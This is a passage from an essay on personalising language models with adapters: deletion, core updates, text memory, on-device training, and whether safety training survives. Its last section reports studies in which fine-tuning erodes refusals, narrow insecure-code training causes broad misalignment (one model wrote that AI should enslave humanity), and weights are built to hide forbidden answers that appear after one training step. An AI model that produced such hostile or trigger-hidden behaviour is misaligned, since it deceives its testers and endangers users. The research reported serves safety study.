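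Liu and colleagues store even less. They leave all the weight matrices unchanged and train small adjustments to the hidden states, first one shared by all users and then one for each user. This took on average 92% fewer values than personal LoRA adapters and scored about as well or better on most tasks. They also tested a single adapter trained on everyone's data. On film tagging it reached 47.8%, and adding a personal adapter raised this to 60.0%. On headlines the personal adapter added only half a point, from 18.6 to 19.1 on ROUGE-1, while the best result from putting old examples in the prompt without fine-tuning was 11.0. Someone who compared only 11.0 with 19.1 would credit personalisation with a gain that came almost entirely from learning how to write headlines. A provider could train the shared model to do that without using anyone's private data.

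All three methods involve training only once, but a personal assistant would have to keep learning for years, and too much training can make it worse. Kim and Kim (2026), in *SPRInG*, divided the histories of 100 researchers and 100 product reviewers into five periods and updated a personal adapter after each one. When they kept training the researchers' adapters on all the data accumulated so far, the score for writing abstracts fell from 31.9 in the second period to 28.2 in the last, below the unpersonalised core's score of 29.8.

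Their remedy is to train on only 30% of each period's new material. For every item, the program compares how probable the user's text looks to the core, *p*(core), and to the current personal copy, *p*(personal), and calculates

score = −log(*p*(personal)/*p*(core)) + log *p*(core)

The first term is high when the adapter has made the text less likely, a sign that the user has changed in a way the adapter does not yet reflect. The second is high when the text looks like normal prose, which filters out gibberish. Training on the top 30% gave an average of 32.4 on abstracts, against 31.2 for a random 30% and 30.0 for all the data. On reviews, the choice made hardly any difference (31.3, 31.2 and 30.9).

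A score that favours novelty can favour text that reflects only a temporary change. The text from the translator's week of rush jobs was well written and unlike her usual correspondence, so the program would probably have picked it for training. Kim and Kim acknowledge that passing changes of topic can distort the score, though they report that the method worked reasonably well despite noisy histories and sudden shifts.

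### Deleting a user by deleting a file

*Separable Expert Architecture* (Schneider, Schoenegger and Bariach, Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a system built around the fact that a separate file is easy to delete. The system's governing rule is that nothing specific to a user may enter the shared weights.

The system has a frozen core and four shared adapters, for security, code, data and general questions. A router sets the mix of the four for each question. Everything personal to a user is stored in one 2–5 MB folder, which Schneider and colleagues call a proxy. It contains a rank-4 adapter, a list of preferences that biases the router towards the user's favourite subjects, and steering vectors, which the software adds to the hidden states to make answers, for example, more formal or more technical.

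To remove a user, the system first answers a set of neutral questions with the user's folder unloaded and checks that the answers match a stored baseline. It then overwrites and deletes the folder, and records that it has done so. Schneider and colleagues claim that this removes the user's influence completely and with certainty, which no method for editing data out of shared weights can guarantee.

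Schneider and colleagues tried it with two small models, four invented users and 20 questions. They compared answers using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of answers use words with the same frequencies and grows as those frequencies diverge. Models choose words partly at random, so even two runs of the same model differ, here by about 0.15. A comparison passed if the divergence was no more than twice that amount, and 82% of comparisons passed for one model and 89% for the other. If the limit had been equal to the difference between runs, only 24% and 17% would have passed. If it had been three times that difference, 97% and 99% would have passed.

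Although the method is exact, it fails its own test in more than one case in ten. Schneider and colleagues attribute these failures to random variation, and they are very probably right, since with the folder unloaded the system runs the same program on the same weights as the baseline did. But if the failures are random, the passes prove little either. They give no corresponding figure for answers with the folder still loaded, so it's unclear how often the check would detect a folder that someone had forgotten to remove. The check could also miss the worst kind of failure, in which some of a user's data has leaked into one of the shared adapters. The provider has to renew the stored baseline whenever it updates the shared parts, so the leak could affect both the baseline and the answers compared with it, and they would match.

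The guarantee therefore depends on the rule, as Schneider and colleagues say. If no training on a user's data ever changes the core or the shared adapters, deleting the folder removes everything the weights have learned from her. But the emails used for training, the chat logs and the backups are outside the folder, and the provider has to delete them separately. Someone may also have copied the folder. Schneider and colleagues warn that it gathers a person's habits in one convenient place, and that a thief might be able to load it onto his own download of an open-weight core.

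The rule may also be hard to keep. As a next step, Schneider and colleagues propose improving the shared adapters with data from users' interactions, the temptation described in the previous section. They would protect users with differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit how much any one person can affect the result. Deleting a user's folder would then no longer remove all of her influence, though what remained could be very small.

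Deleting the adapter file also removes everything the adapter learned, because the translator's style and her promises of next-day delivery are stored in the same few million numbers. Retraining the adapter without the mail from the busy week would keep the style and remove the promises, but only if she or the provider had kept the rest of her old mail. Removing one habit precisely may therefore require keeping a lot of private data.

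### When the core is replaced

*A* and *B* are trained to correct one particular set of weights, *W*. If the provider changes *W*, *BA* adds the same correction to different weights, and the eight values that *A* extracts from its input may no longer represent what they did during training.

Even compressing the core can cause this. In *CAR-LoRA*, Khan, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter on Llama 3.1 8B with 16-bit weights, then used it with versions of the core rounded to 8 and 4 bits, as a phone or laptop might need. Its accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 38.9% to 21.9% at 8 bits and 16.3% at 4 bits. Adapters trained specifically for the compressed cores reached 38.5%, so compression alone does not explain the drop. To address this, Khan and colleagues switch at random between differently compressed versions of the core during training, so the adapter has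 to find corrections that work for all of them. They report that one such adapter does about as well as several specialised ones.

They also claim that adapters tolerate later updates to the core without any special preparation. Their evidence comes from updates they simulated by training the core a little further on four public datasets. Chen and colleagues tested a real update to the open-weight model Qwen3-4B, whose makers released a version in 2025 with the same structure and further training. They had trained film-tagging adapters for 19 people on the old version, and all of them loaded on the new one without errors. However, accuracy fell from 58.9% to 51.6%. It fell for 18 of the 19 people, and the adapters on the new version mistagged 23% of the films they had tagged correctly on the old one. The two findings are compatible, since *ReLoRA* (2026) found that whether a transferred adapter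 works depends on how its core has changed. But the test on a real release is the better guide for someone whose assistant is about to be updated.

When a new model generation has a different structure, the old adapter won't load. Qwen3.5-2B has 24 layers instead of its predecessor's 28, with a different design in three quarters of the 24, and a vocabulary of 248,000 tokens instead of 152,000. A company can retrain its app's adapter on its own servers, as Apple's developers had to do. But retraining a personal adapter requires the user's private data, including her past choices, which the device may have already discarded.

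Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by using the old personal model to train the new one. Before the old core is replaced, the old model tags a set of film descriptions again, and the program records the probability it assigns to each of the 15 tags. The program then unloads the old model and trains an adapter for the new core to reproduce those probabilities. The procedure can run on a phone, and it needs the old film descriptions but not the tags the user gave them. Across three changes of core generation, accuracy went from 54.3% to 56.2%, from 58.9% to 59.5% and from 57.0% to 56.7%. Using a generic adapter on the new core would have lowered accuracy by 12 to 15 points.

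Since the new adapter copies the old one's behaviour, it copies its mistakes too. Chen and colleagues found that retraining on the user's real choices corrected more of the old model's mistakes, whereas their method tended to preserve mistakes and correct answers alike. The translator's assistant would go on promising next-day delivery after the upgrade. When Chen and colleagues used public film descriptions instead of the user's own, the new adapters still came within two points of the old accuracy. An old adapter and its core can therefore pass on most of a person's tastes even after every record of her choices is gone, so a provider that promises to forget her has to find all the adapters derived from hers.

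### Text memory or weights?

Plain-text memory avoids most of these difficulties. A text file is easy to read and correct, and it needs no training. It also doesn't depend on a particular set of weights, so it still works when the core is replaced, and the translator could even take it to another company's assistant. The argument for adapters is that they give better results, but the evidence for this depends heavily on how much data a user has.

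The table compares two ways of personalizing a model for film tagging. The "text" column gives the accuracy when the software added a few of the user's past films and their tags to the prompt. The "adapter" column gives the accuracy with an adapter trained on the user's history in the ordinary way.

| Test | Core model | Past films per user | Text | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B | 10 | 36.9% | 37.3% |
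| Li and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 10 | 40.3% | 41.7% |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3.5-2B | 92–251 | 39.4% | 56.7% |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B | 92–251 | 49.8% | 61.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | Phi-4-mini | 92–251 | 50.9% | 57.2% |

With ten films, an adapter trained from scratch did almost no better than a few lines of text. With around a hundred, it was 6 to 17 points better. The tests differ in other ways (both of Park and colleagues' conditions, text and adapter, also included a written summary of the user's tastes), so the rows can't be compared exactly. But the pattern makes sense, and it agrees with the results for Panza, which needed fewer than 100 emails.

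These figures probably understate what text can do. Chen and colleagues put at most eight past films into the prompt and used models small enough to run on a phone. A large current model could read all 251 and might well infer the person's taste from them, but none of these studies tested that.

Stored text can also make the output worse when the software retrieves the wrong passage. In Kim and Kim's experiment on product reviews, adding retrieved reviews to the prompt lowered the score from 30.2 to 27.6, apparently because a person's review of a kettle is little help in writing their review of a novel. Their system uses past texts only when the match is strong enough. It then runs the personal copy twice for each word, once with the retrieved text and once without, and averages the two sets of probabilities. This takes up to twice as much computation per word. On abstracts, the adapter alone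 scored 32.4, and the adapter with retrieval scored 35.1. The two kinds of memory seem to pick up different things, so the translator's assistant could keep her tone in an adapter, and her rates and her clients' deadlines in a file that she can check.

People disagree about whether text could eventually replace weight updates altogether, as the trend towards managing context might suggest. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that it cannot. He thinks notes and a frozen model may be enough for remembering facts and preferences, but that open-ended learning, in which a mind explores a new field and keeps building new ideas on earlier ones, would require changes to the weights. A frozen model has to interpret every note using the concepts it learned in training. If a subject requires many new concepts that build on each other, the notes get longer but the model gets no better at understanding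 them.

How much of this applies to personal assistants depends on what people want from them. A translator who wants her assistant to match her tone and remember her prices needs very little open-ended learning from it, while someone who wants an assistant to learn a job over several years, as Patel hopes, needs a lot. Byrnes's argument is hard to test now because no system keeps up open-ended learning for long enough, by either route.

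If he is right, small adapters may also be inadequate. A rank-8 adapter changes a model's behaviour within narrow limits, which is enough for a writing style but probably not for years of new expertise. A provider could raise the rank, but at rank 2,048, *A* and *B* together have as many entries as the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix they modify. An adapter of that rank on all the model's matrices would take up about as much space as a full copy.

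## Why run the personal copy on the user's own hardware, and can that hardware do it?

A hosted adapter already keeps the translator's style and habits out of everyone else's model, so running her copy at home needs some further justification. Supporters say that it keeps her mail private, protects her from changes in a provider's prices or plans, and lets her decide what the copy learns. Some add that a world of differing models would not share a single flaw. George Hotz, who blogs as geohot, holds this last view, but he also gives a good reason to doubt that most people will run their copies at home. In *tiny corp's product* (2026), he predicts that the cloud will win if models stay frozen and learn only from text in the context, because a server can handle many users' requests together at lower cost. He concedes this against his own interest, since his company sells computers for running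 and training models at home.

### Keeping the mail at home

If the translator trains and runs the copy on her own laptop, no AI provider holds correspondence that it could leak or hand over to a court. In a talk on AI for Android phones, Muntenescu (2026) gives the example of an app feature that handles banking information. The phone processes the prompt without sending it to a server, and the feature also works offline. For a hospital or law firm whose rules forbid sending records to an outside company, local training may be the only option.

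Running the model locally protects the user's data only from the company that would otherwise have run it. Her email provider still has her mail. A thief who takes her laptop gets the mail and the adapter, from which he may be able to extract some of that mail. *World's First SoulMate AI Semiconductor*, a press release from the South Korean university KAIST about a chip for personal assistants, therefore claims too much when it promises to block "any risk" of personal data leaks.

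A local feature may also use the cloud some of the time. *Gemini Nano*, Google's documentation for its phone model, describes a "hybrid" tool that lets apps send requests to larger Gemini models on Google's servers when the phone model is unavailable. The phone model itself runs inside AICore, a system service that has no direct internet access and keeps no record of inputs or outputs. But a personal copy needs records to learn from, so old mail or feedback must be stored somewhere on the device, and someone has to protect it.

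### Outliving the provider

If a provider raised its prices or closed its service, the translator could lose an assistant that had learned her habits over a year. A copy on her laptop would keep working. Hotz does not think this will drive people to local models. In his view, either open models will be so poor that people prefer closed ones, however badly the makers treat their users, or open models will be good enough that many companies will compete to run them. In the second case, a host that abused its position would lose customers to another host with the same weights.

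That reply works for the core model, but for a personal copy it works only if the user can take her adapter with her. If she has both an open-weight core and her own adapter file, she is protected and could run them on a rented server instead of her laptop.

Running a closed model locally gives the user much less control. Apple's decision to drop adapters affected models running on people's own phones. Even before that, an operating system update could change the model an app relied on without the developer doing anything, so when Apple introduced a new version of its on-device model in February 2026, it advised developers to test their prompts again.

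Running the model on her own hardware does help once the core is old, because a host has little reason to keep an outdated model available for a few customers. She can keep running it on her laptop for as long as the laptop lasts.

### Deciding what the copy learns

In the talk *What does it take to build a personal, local, private AI Agent*, Chintala (2025), a co-founder of the neural network library PyTorch, says a personal agent's owner needs to control what it knows and does. The essayist Gwern wants software that logs everything a person does in their notes and trains a local model to imitate them. The person would approve or reject the actions the model predicts. Running it locally would avoid the limits set by cloud providers, whom Gwern accuses of jealously protecting their generic chatbots. Gwern separately proposes a "guardian angel", a model that shares one person's goals and helps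 defend that person's interests. Gwern argues that a model that identifies as one particular person should be hard to trick, because a stranger's hidden instructions would seem absurd from that person's point of view. Whether training on someone's habits would have this effect is an open question.

Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin, the founders of Engram, make a commercial version of the argument in Sequoia Capital's podcast *Memory and Continual Learning*. They imagine everyone having their own model that never stops training. Lin's reason is that much of what people want a model to learn is private or conflicts with what somebody else wants. Two firms may want the same task done in incompatible ways, and no single set of weights can satisfy both.

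To do this, Biderman says, Engram needs "white box access to the weights", meaning it must be able to read and change them directly. It can arrange this with a company that owns a closed model, but finds open models easier. The model does not have to run on the user's own machine. Engram trains adapters for teams, in workspaces such as those of the note-taking company Notion. Biderman explains that teams have collected more material over the years and are more disciplined about it, and mentions personal phones as a target for "one day". When a team shares a model, an individual employee may have little control over what it learns.

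A provider could also let the translator choose which emails train her hosted adapter, and could delete the adapter on request, but she would have to trust the provider to do as she asked. On her own laptop she can check, and she can train the copy in ways a provider would refuse. She could still choose the training data badly. If the copy learns from every draft she approves in a hurry, it will learn the rash promises of next-day delivery wherever it runs.

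### Many different models

Hotz is most worried about sameness. Everybody now uses the same few models, with the same weights and biases, and he predicts a "staggering" loss of diversity if this continues. He doesn't think instructions in a text file solve the problem. He asks whether everything unique about a person can fit into 10 kilobytes of instructions, and compares writing such a file to putting on a costume.

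The 8.4 MB adapter from the previous section is 840 times as large as Hotz's text file, so by size alone it can hold far more. But if a million people add small adapters to the same core model, a gap in its knowledge or a bias in its judgment will probably survive in most of their copies. Avoiding a shared flaw takes different core models, or much heavier retraining than most people could manage at home. Hosted adapters would also differ from one another just as much as local ones do. Hotz offers no data on the harm from sameness, but the concern is reasonable, because if all assistants make the same mistake, none of them will catch it.

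### When would local running be cheaper?

Hotz thinks local models can beat the cloud on cost only if each user's model really learns, so that every user needs "entirely different compute". The arithmetic in the previous section supports him. If users differ only by small adapters, a server can fetch the core once for all of them, while every laptop has to fetch its own. The cloud would lose this saving only if the models learned so much that each user needed a separate copy of the whole model. Even then, a provider could keep its machines busy all day, while a home computer is idle most of the time.

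Some people need local models whatever they cost. Hotz mentions self-driving cars and fighting robots, which can't wait for a distant server. *Towards On-Device Personalization* (Zhong, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of assistants in cars that drive through areas with no signal.

They also argue that a provider would have to train a separate model for each user, so its training costs would grow at least as fast as its number of users. Training on users' devices spares the provider this cost but uses the users' electricity and time. However, most people already own a phone, and its processor does little at night.

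### Why training needs more memory than running

Recent phones can run a small model comfortably. Google lists Gemma-4-E2B, an open model that takes up 2.58 GB, at 52 tokens a second on a Samsung S26 Ultra and 56 on an iPhone 17 Pro, which is faster than most people read. The first word appears after about 0.3 seconds.

Long prompts are harder for a phone. The same Samsung phone processes 3,808 prompt tokens a second on its graphics processor and 557 on its main processor. Biderman claims that a model trained on a team's affairs can answer a question in at most 100 tokens when the best general models would use 100,000. This is a founder's claim, not a measurement. At those speeds, the phone would need at least 26 seconds to process 100,000 prompt tokens on the graphics processor and three minutes on the main one. Zhong and colleagues also say that small models make poor use of examples in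 a prompt. A phone therefore has more to gain than a server from storing what the model learns in the weights.

Training a model takes much more memory than running it. When a model is only writing text, it can discard most of one layer's results as soon as the next layer has used them. A training program has to work out how each adjustable weight affected the error in the final output. It works backward from the last layer to the first, and at each layer it needs the numbers that passed through on the way forward, called activations, so it must store them until then.

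The program also has to store a correction, called a gradient, for each weight it trains, along with two running averages per weight for the optimiser (the part that adjusts the weights). For a model with 1.7 billion weights, the weights and gradients take up 3.4 GB each at 16 bits per value, and the averages take up 13.6 GB at 32 bits per value. Even without activations, full fine-tuning would therefore need 20.4 GB, far more memory than most phones have.

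With LoRA, the program needs gradients and averages only for the adapter. Chen and colleagues trained 35 MB adapters on a model of this size, and each adapter takes up about 0.2 GB together with its gradients and averages. Rounding the frozen core to 8 bits reduces it to 1.7 GB. But the program still has to store activations, because the error has to travel back through the frozen layers to reach the adapters in the early ones. If the program stores 15 lists of 2,048 numbers at each of 28 layers, each token needs 1.7 MB, and an email of 500 tokens needs almost 0.9 GB. Programmers can save memory by discarding some activations and recalculating them later, but then training takes longer.

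### Training on a phone

Tether's *An Edge-First Generalized LLM LoRA Fine-Tuning Framework for Heterogeneous GPUs* (2025) describes QVAC, free software that trains adapters on phones as well as computers. Tether, best known for its cryptocurrency, added LoRA training to llama.cpp, a popular program for running open models on ordinary hardware. llama.cpp's existing training code adjusted all the weights and ran only on the main processor, which made it too slow for phones.

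Tether's engineers also found that training kept crashing on the Adreno 830, a Qualcomm graphics processor for phones. They traced the crashes to an undocumented limit in its driver on how much data a single operation could handle, and fixed the problem by splitting large multiplications into pieces under 128 MiB. A matrix with 152,000 rows and 2,048 columns, about the size of the one that turns a small model's results into words, takes up 311 MB at 8 bits per value, so the program would have to process it in at least three pieces.

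Tether timed the training of an adapter for a 1.7-billion-weight model at 8 bits, with eight passes through the training data.

| Hardware | One pass | Eight passes |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 4090 (desktop) | 5.5 minutes | 45 minutes |
| AMD 7900 XTX (desktop) | 13 minutes | 1.7 hours |
| Apple M3 Pro (laptop) | 40 minutes | 5.3 hours |
| Adreno 830 (phone) | 1 hour 40 minutes | 13 hours |
| Mali-G715 (phone) | 7 hours 40 minutes | 61 hours |

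A laptop can do this overnight. The faster phone takes longer than a night and the slower one takes two and a half days, even though the amount of data was evidently small. Tether's experiments used 200 invented emails and 297 medical questions.

Daily updates would be quicker. If the timed run used the 200 emails, the faster phone spent about 30 seconds on each email in each pass. Training on ten new emails a day, with eight passes, would take that phone 40 minutes and the slower one about three hours. Both could finish while charging. But Kim and Kim found that repeated training can make a copy worse, so updating every night may not be a good idea even if the phone can do it.

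Energy and heat are further obstacles, and Tether's article gives no figures for either. KAIST's press release implies that a typical smartphone processor uses about 5 watts. At that rate, a 13-hour run would take 65 watt-hours. That is more than three charges of a large phone battery, which holds about 19 watt-hours, so the phone would have to stay plugged in. Nearly all of that energy turns into heat, and a phone has no fan, so its processor slows down when it gets too hot.

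Tether's adapters performed close to those trained with standard software. A language model judge picked the answers from Tether's adapters 45–48% of the time, and those from the standard ones 52–55%. On the medical questions, Tether's adapters scored 79–94% and the standard ones 78–86%. This is good evidence that Tether's software trains correctly on unusual hardware. The results show little about how well an adapter can imitate a real person, because a machine wrote all the emails.

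### A chip that learns from feedback

KAIST demonstrated its SoulMate chip at a conference in San Francisco in February 2026 and announced it in March. The chip runs Llama 3.2 1B, an open model with about a billion weights, and combines retrieval from past conversations with LoRA training. Cohen's *The world's first AI 'SoulMate' learns and adapts to you in real-time* gives technical details that the press release leaves out.

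During a conversation, the chip searches a 32 MB store of earlier dialogue and adds relevant passages to the prompt, bringing it to about 1,000 tokens. It also saves the user's feedback in a 4 MB memory. It updates the adapter using pairs of responses, making the one the user accepted more likely and the one the user rejected less likely.

The two responses in a pair often share more than 70% of their text. Training on each one separately repeats much of the same calculation, with opposite effects, and the researchers found that this redundant work used 73% of the energy spent on adaptation. SoulMate includes hardware that detects the overlap and avoids much of the repeated work. Another part of SoulMate handles long prompts, because adding personal context could otherwise make replies more than ten times slower.

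KAIST reports a response time of 216.4 milliseconds and a power consumption of 9.8 milliwatts, about 1/500 of a typical smartphone processor's. Cohen gives the same response time but writes that the system runs within 180.5 milliwatts, about 18 times KAIST's figure. The two power figures are probably for different kinds of operation. Even the higher one would be very low for a phone, but it is the better starting point for estimating battery life.

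According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *KAIST-created SoulMate to live on your device as personal AI*, the researchers call SoulMate the first AI that can both run and train on a device without a cloud server. Tether's software had already done this on ordinary phones in 2025, so SoulMate's novelty is its low power use and specialised hardware. Neither the press release nor Cohen's article reports how closely SoulMate's answers came to match a user's taste. A user's acceptance of a response is also weak evidence that the response was good, as Kongsilp's experiments with polite customers showed. KAIST plans to sell the chip through a start-up, OnNeuro AI, around 2027.

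### Getting help from the cloud

When one person's examples are too few, Zhong and colleagues have a large cloud model invent more. They call the method CDCDA-PLM.

The user's device first uploads her data. For a task with fixed answers, such as tagging films, the cloud model rewrites each film description several times and keeps the tag she chose. For a writing task, it generates both a new request and a response. A program then filters out examples that differ too much in meaning from the originals, add too little variety, or have an unsuitable length. The device downloads the rest and trains its adapter on them and her own data. After that, the personal copy runs offline. Zhong and colleagues tested the method on six personalisation tasks and report promising results.

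The upload removes much of the privacy advantage, because the provider sees her old emails during preparation even if it never sees the drafts she writes later. Training on the generated responses may also give the model on her device some of the cloud model's style instead of hers. A user with a good laptop could avoid the upload by running an open model on it to generate the examples. Panza, the email assistant, already uses the local model to generate its training instructions, though the emails are the user's own.

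### Who trains the adapters on today's phones?

Neither Apple nor Google documents a way for a phone's owner to train a personal adapter for the built-in model.

For Apple's devices, app developers trained the adapters, an option that ended with OS 27. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* lists what they needed: a Mac with at least 32 GB of memory or a Linux machine with a graphics processor, and between 100 and 1,000 examples for a basic task or over 5,000 for a complex one. Each adapter took up about 160 MB. Apple advised developers to try better prompts first, and they had to test each adapter for quality and safety and ask Apple for permission to distribute it.

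App developers can still bring their own models through Apple's Core AI framework, or connect models that run on MLX, Apple's open-source machine-learning software. An app could then train an adapter on the user's phone without Apple's system model. An independent package, *swift adapt*, offers this kind of training, and its developer says MLX's own version is only example code. Many developers may prefer hosted models because they are easier to use. Apple gives small developers free use of its larger models on its own servers, and its framework also connects to hosted models such as Claude and Gemini.

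On Android, Google itself trains the adapters for Gemini Nano. Chang, Huang and Yan (2025), in *The latest Gemini Nano with on-device ML Kit GenAI APIs*, explain that the company tests each feature, such as summarising or proofreading, in each language it supports. If the results aren't good enough, it trains an adapter for that feature. These adapters make the feature equally reliable on different phones, but they aren't personalised to the phone's owner.

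Google has also let developers load adapters onto its open Gemma models through its LLM Inference API. Google describes how a developer trains the adapter elsewhere, converts it and puts the file on the phone. It called this support experimental, and on Android the app has to choose the adapter when it loads the model. Google seems to be phasing out the tool. riderx (2026), an outside developer, wrote in April that Google had deprecated it on Android and iOS, and a Google engineer took questions about moving to its successor, LiteRT-LM, in the conference talk *From 46% to 90%* (Brick, 2026).

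A determined user can therefore train a personal copy today with QVAC or Panza, and a company can hire Engram. Hotz wants to sell a computer that would update its weights as it interacted with its owner, but he says it is "many years away".

### A smaller core, or an older one

The biggest drawback of running the model locally is that the core has to fit on the device. The models in these experiments have between one and four billion parameters, and Cohen writes that current assistants often need more than 10 billion parameters and 8 GB of memory. An adapter can teach a small core to write like the translator, but it won't supply legal vocabulary or reasoning the core lacks. She might end up with an assistant that writes like her but misreads contracts. Sending the difficult work to a hosted model would solve this, but she would then be uploading her most confidential documents.

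A more powerful home computer can fine-tune larger models, but it costs more. The podcast Latent Space described Hotz's first tinybox as a $15,000 computer with 144 GB of graphics memory. At 12 bytes per weight, as in the calculation above, it could fully fine-tune a model of at most 12 billion weights, and fewer in practice because activations also take up memory. With adapters and a compressed core, it could handle much larger models.

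Open models also tend to lag behind closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated the gap at about four months. That delay hardly matters for drafting emails, but it matters more for work at the edge of what models can do, such as long programming tasks. Most people can't run the largest open models at home, so the gap is wider for them.

Whether personal training makes up for this depends on what the copy learns. Biderman expects that there will always be specialised tasks that general models handle badly at first and master three to six months later. If he and Epoch are both roughly right, training an open model on such a task may do little more than cancel out its late start. The translator's rates, her clients' habits and her way of writing to them are different, because no general model will ever learn them from public data.

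## Does a personal copy keep the safety training of the original model?

Whether the translator runs her copy at home or on a provider's servers, it starts from a core that has already had safety training. The copy isn't guaranteed to refuse everything the core refused, even though training an adapter changes none of the core's weights.

The adapter adds a correction to the output of every matrix it modifies, and the next layer receives the sum. Even if that layer's own weights are frozen, its input has changed, so it passes an altered result to the layer after it. By the last layer, dozens of small changes can have added up. The model produces refusals through the same calculation as any other reply, so the adapter can affect them too.

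Unloading the adapter brings the refusals back, but somebody first has to notice that they have gone.

### Harmless data can weaken refusals

Researchers have known about this problem since 2023. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues collected 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta or OpenAI prohibited. They used these requests to test GPT-3.5 Turbo and a version of Llama 2 with seven billion weights, before and after fine-tuning the models on ordinary instructions. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful.

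Training for one pass on Alpaca, a public set of general instructions with helpful answers, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers to the 330 requests from 5.5% to 31.8%, and Llama 2's from 0.3% to 16.1%. A similar dataset, Dolly, did somewhat less damage. Qi and colleagues suggest that the models may have forgotten part of their safety training, or that training them to be more helpful may have conflicted with training them to refuse.

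Larger training steps and smaller batches also generally weakened the refusals more. A personal copy can hardly avoid small batches, since the translator's ten new emails a day are far fewer than the 128 examples per batch that Qi and colleagues used for Llama 2. More passes through the data did not necessarily raise the rate of harmful answers further, probably because overtrained models had become worse at answering any request. An incompetent model can therefore look safe, which supports the view in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) that testers should take capability into account.

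Both models are long out of date, and Qi and colleagues' main experiments on Llama 2 adjusted all its weights. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, tested adapters. They gave the basic Llama 2 model their own safety training, using 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Then they trained rank-8 adapters on three harmless tasks and measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer.

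The rate was 66.0% after training on 5,000 school mathematics problems, 46.4% after Python programming, and only 6.2% after labelling sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The core and the size of the adapter were the same each time, so the kind of task evidently makes a great difference. One possible reason is that a worked solution or a program is a long answer that fulfils a request, while a sentiment label is a word or two. If so, training an email assistant such as Panza, which learns from pairs of instructions and emails, is among the riskier tasks.

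For a commercial model, the danger is probably lower than these rates suggest, because its developer will have done much more safety training than Alssum and colleagues could. But their experiment shows that an adapter trained on harmless material can undo refusals while the core stays frozen.

### A narrow flaw can change unrelated answers

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour unrelated to refusals. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security holes. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary, the original model rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned model did so more than 80% of the time. The fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers, meaning answers hostile to human interests, to about 20% of a particular set of questions unrelated to code, while the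 original model gave none. When the researchers asked for philosophical reflections, the fine-tuned model wrote that AI should enslave humanity, and it sometimes gave violent advice on other topics.

Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. The 20% applies to the questions they selected, so it isn't a rate for everyday conversation.

*Emergent Misalignment*, the group's earlier paper, included a control in which the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The broad effect disappeared, so writing bad code was not enough to cause it, and the model seems to have learned something from giving bad code to people who had not asked for it. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment on four models, two from OpenAI and two much larger Qwen models with rank-32 adapters. It also trained a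 matched version of each on secure code, to separate the effect of the flaw from that of fine-tuning in general. Training on insecure code lowered the alignment scores of all four models, based on 30 answers to each of eight open-ended questions.

A very small adapter can have the same effect. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations for extreme sports instead of code. They found emergent misalignment in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, and a single adapter of rank 1, the lowest possible, was enough. The review notes that these models may still refuse direct harmful requests, so a test like Qi and colleagues' could miss the change.

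How the behaviour spreads is still unclear. Betley and colleagues suggest that training a model to behave badly in one task reinforces bad behaviour in general. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to see whether a model could learn the narrow task without the broad effect. They found no strong run that learned the task equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. They also found that fine-tuning shifted the model's hidden states in similar directions on training prompts and on unrelated test questions. A flaw may spread because the model uses some of the same internal processes for both kinds of prompt.

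Mixing good examples into the training data can hide misalignment from standard tests without removing it. This matters for personal copies because real mailboxes contain both good and bad examples. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested models trained on a mixture of insecure code and examples of good behaviour. The models appeared aligned in standard tests, even when much of the mixture was insecure code. When the researchers added a system prompt about coding, the models gave misaligned answers, and did so more often if the mixture had contained more insecure code. The pattern was the same for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

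Suppose a salesman routinely misleads customers who complain, but the rest of his sent mail is honest. A copy trained on that mail might pass a general test and then behave badly whenever a complaint came in, perhaps in ways he never had. This is an extrapolation, because the flawed examples in these experiments were deliberate and consistent, and people's bad habits are usually neither. The translator's promises of next-day delivery are rash but not malicious. If the result of the security-class control applies here, her copy is more likely to repeat the promises than to become hostile to people.

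### Passing every test, then failing after one update

*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, proves that black-box testing can't establish that a core will stay safe when people personalise it. Black-box testing is a common method that involves asking a model questions and looking only at its answers.

Suppose there is a set of questions, each paired with an answer the model must not give. A model is statically aligned if it gives none of these answers. It is robustly aligned for a certain set of training data if it still gives none after one training step on that data, whatever the size of the step. Under mild technical conditions, a statically aligned model may not be robustly aligned, and no amount of black-box testing can tell whether it is.

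The proof relies on two sets of weights being able to produce identical answers but respond differently to training. For example, a toy model might multiply its input by one weight, then by another. The output equals the input whether the weights are 1 and 1 or 100 and 0.01, so no question can distinguish the two models.

A training step changes each weight in proportion to the other one, because the other weight determines how much the change affects the output. Suppose the step subtracts 0.0001 times the other weight. In the first model, both weights fall from 1 to 0.9999, and the output becomes 0.9998 times the input. In the second model, the weight of 0.01 falls to zero because the other weight is 100, so the output is zero for every input.

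Bakman and colleagues do the same with matrices. Replacing two successive matrices *W*₁ and *W*₂ with *AW*₁ and *W*₂*A*⁻¹ doesn't change the result, because *A*⁻¹ cancels *A*. They show how to choose *A* so that one training step on a given dataset, even a harmless one, makes the model give a chosen forbidden answer. A model with more hidden units allows more freedom in choosing *A*, so the number of forbidden answers that can be hidden in it may grow in proportion to its size.

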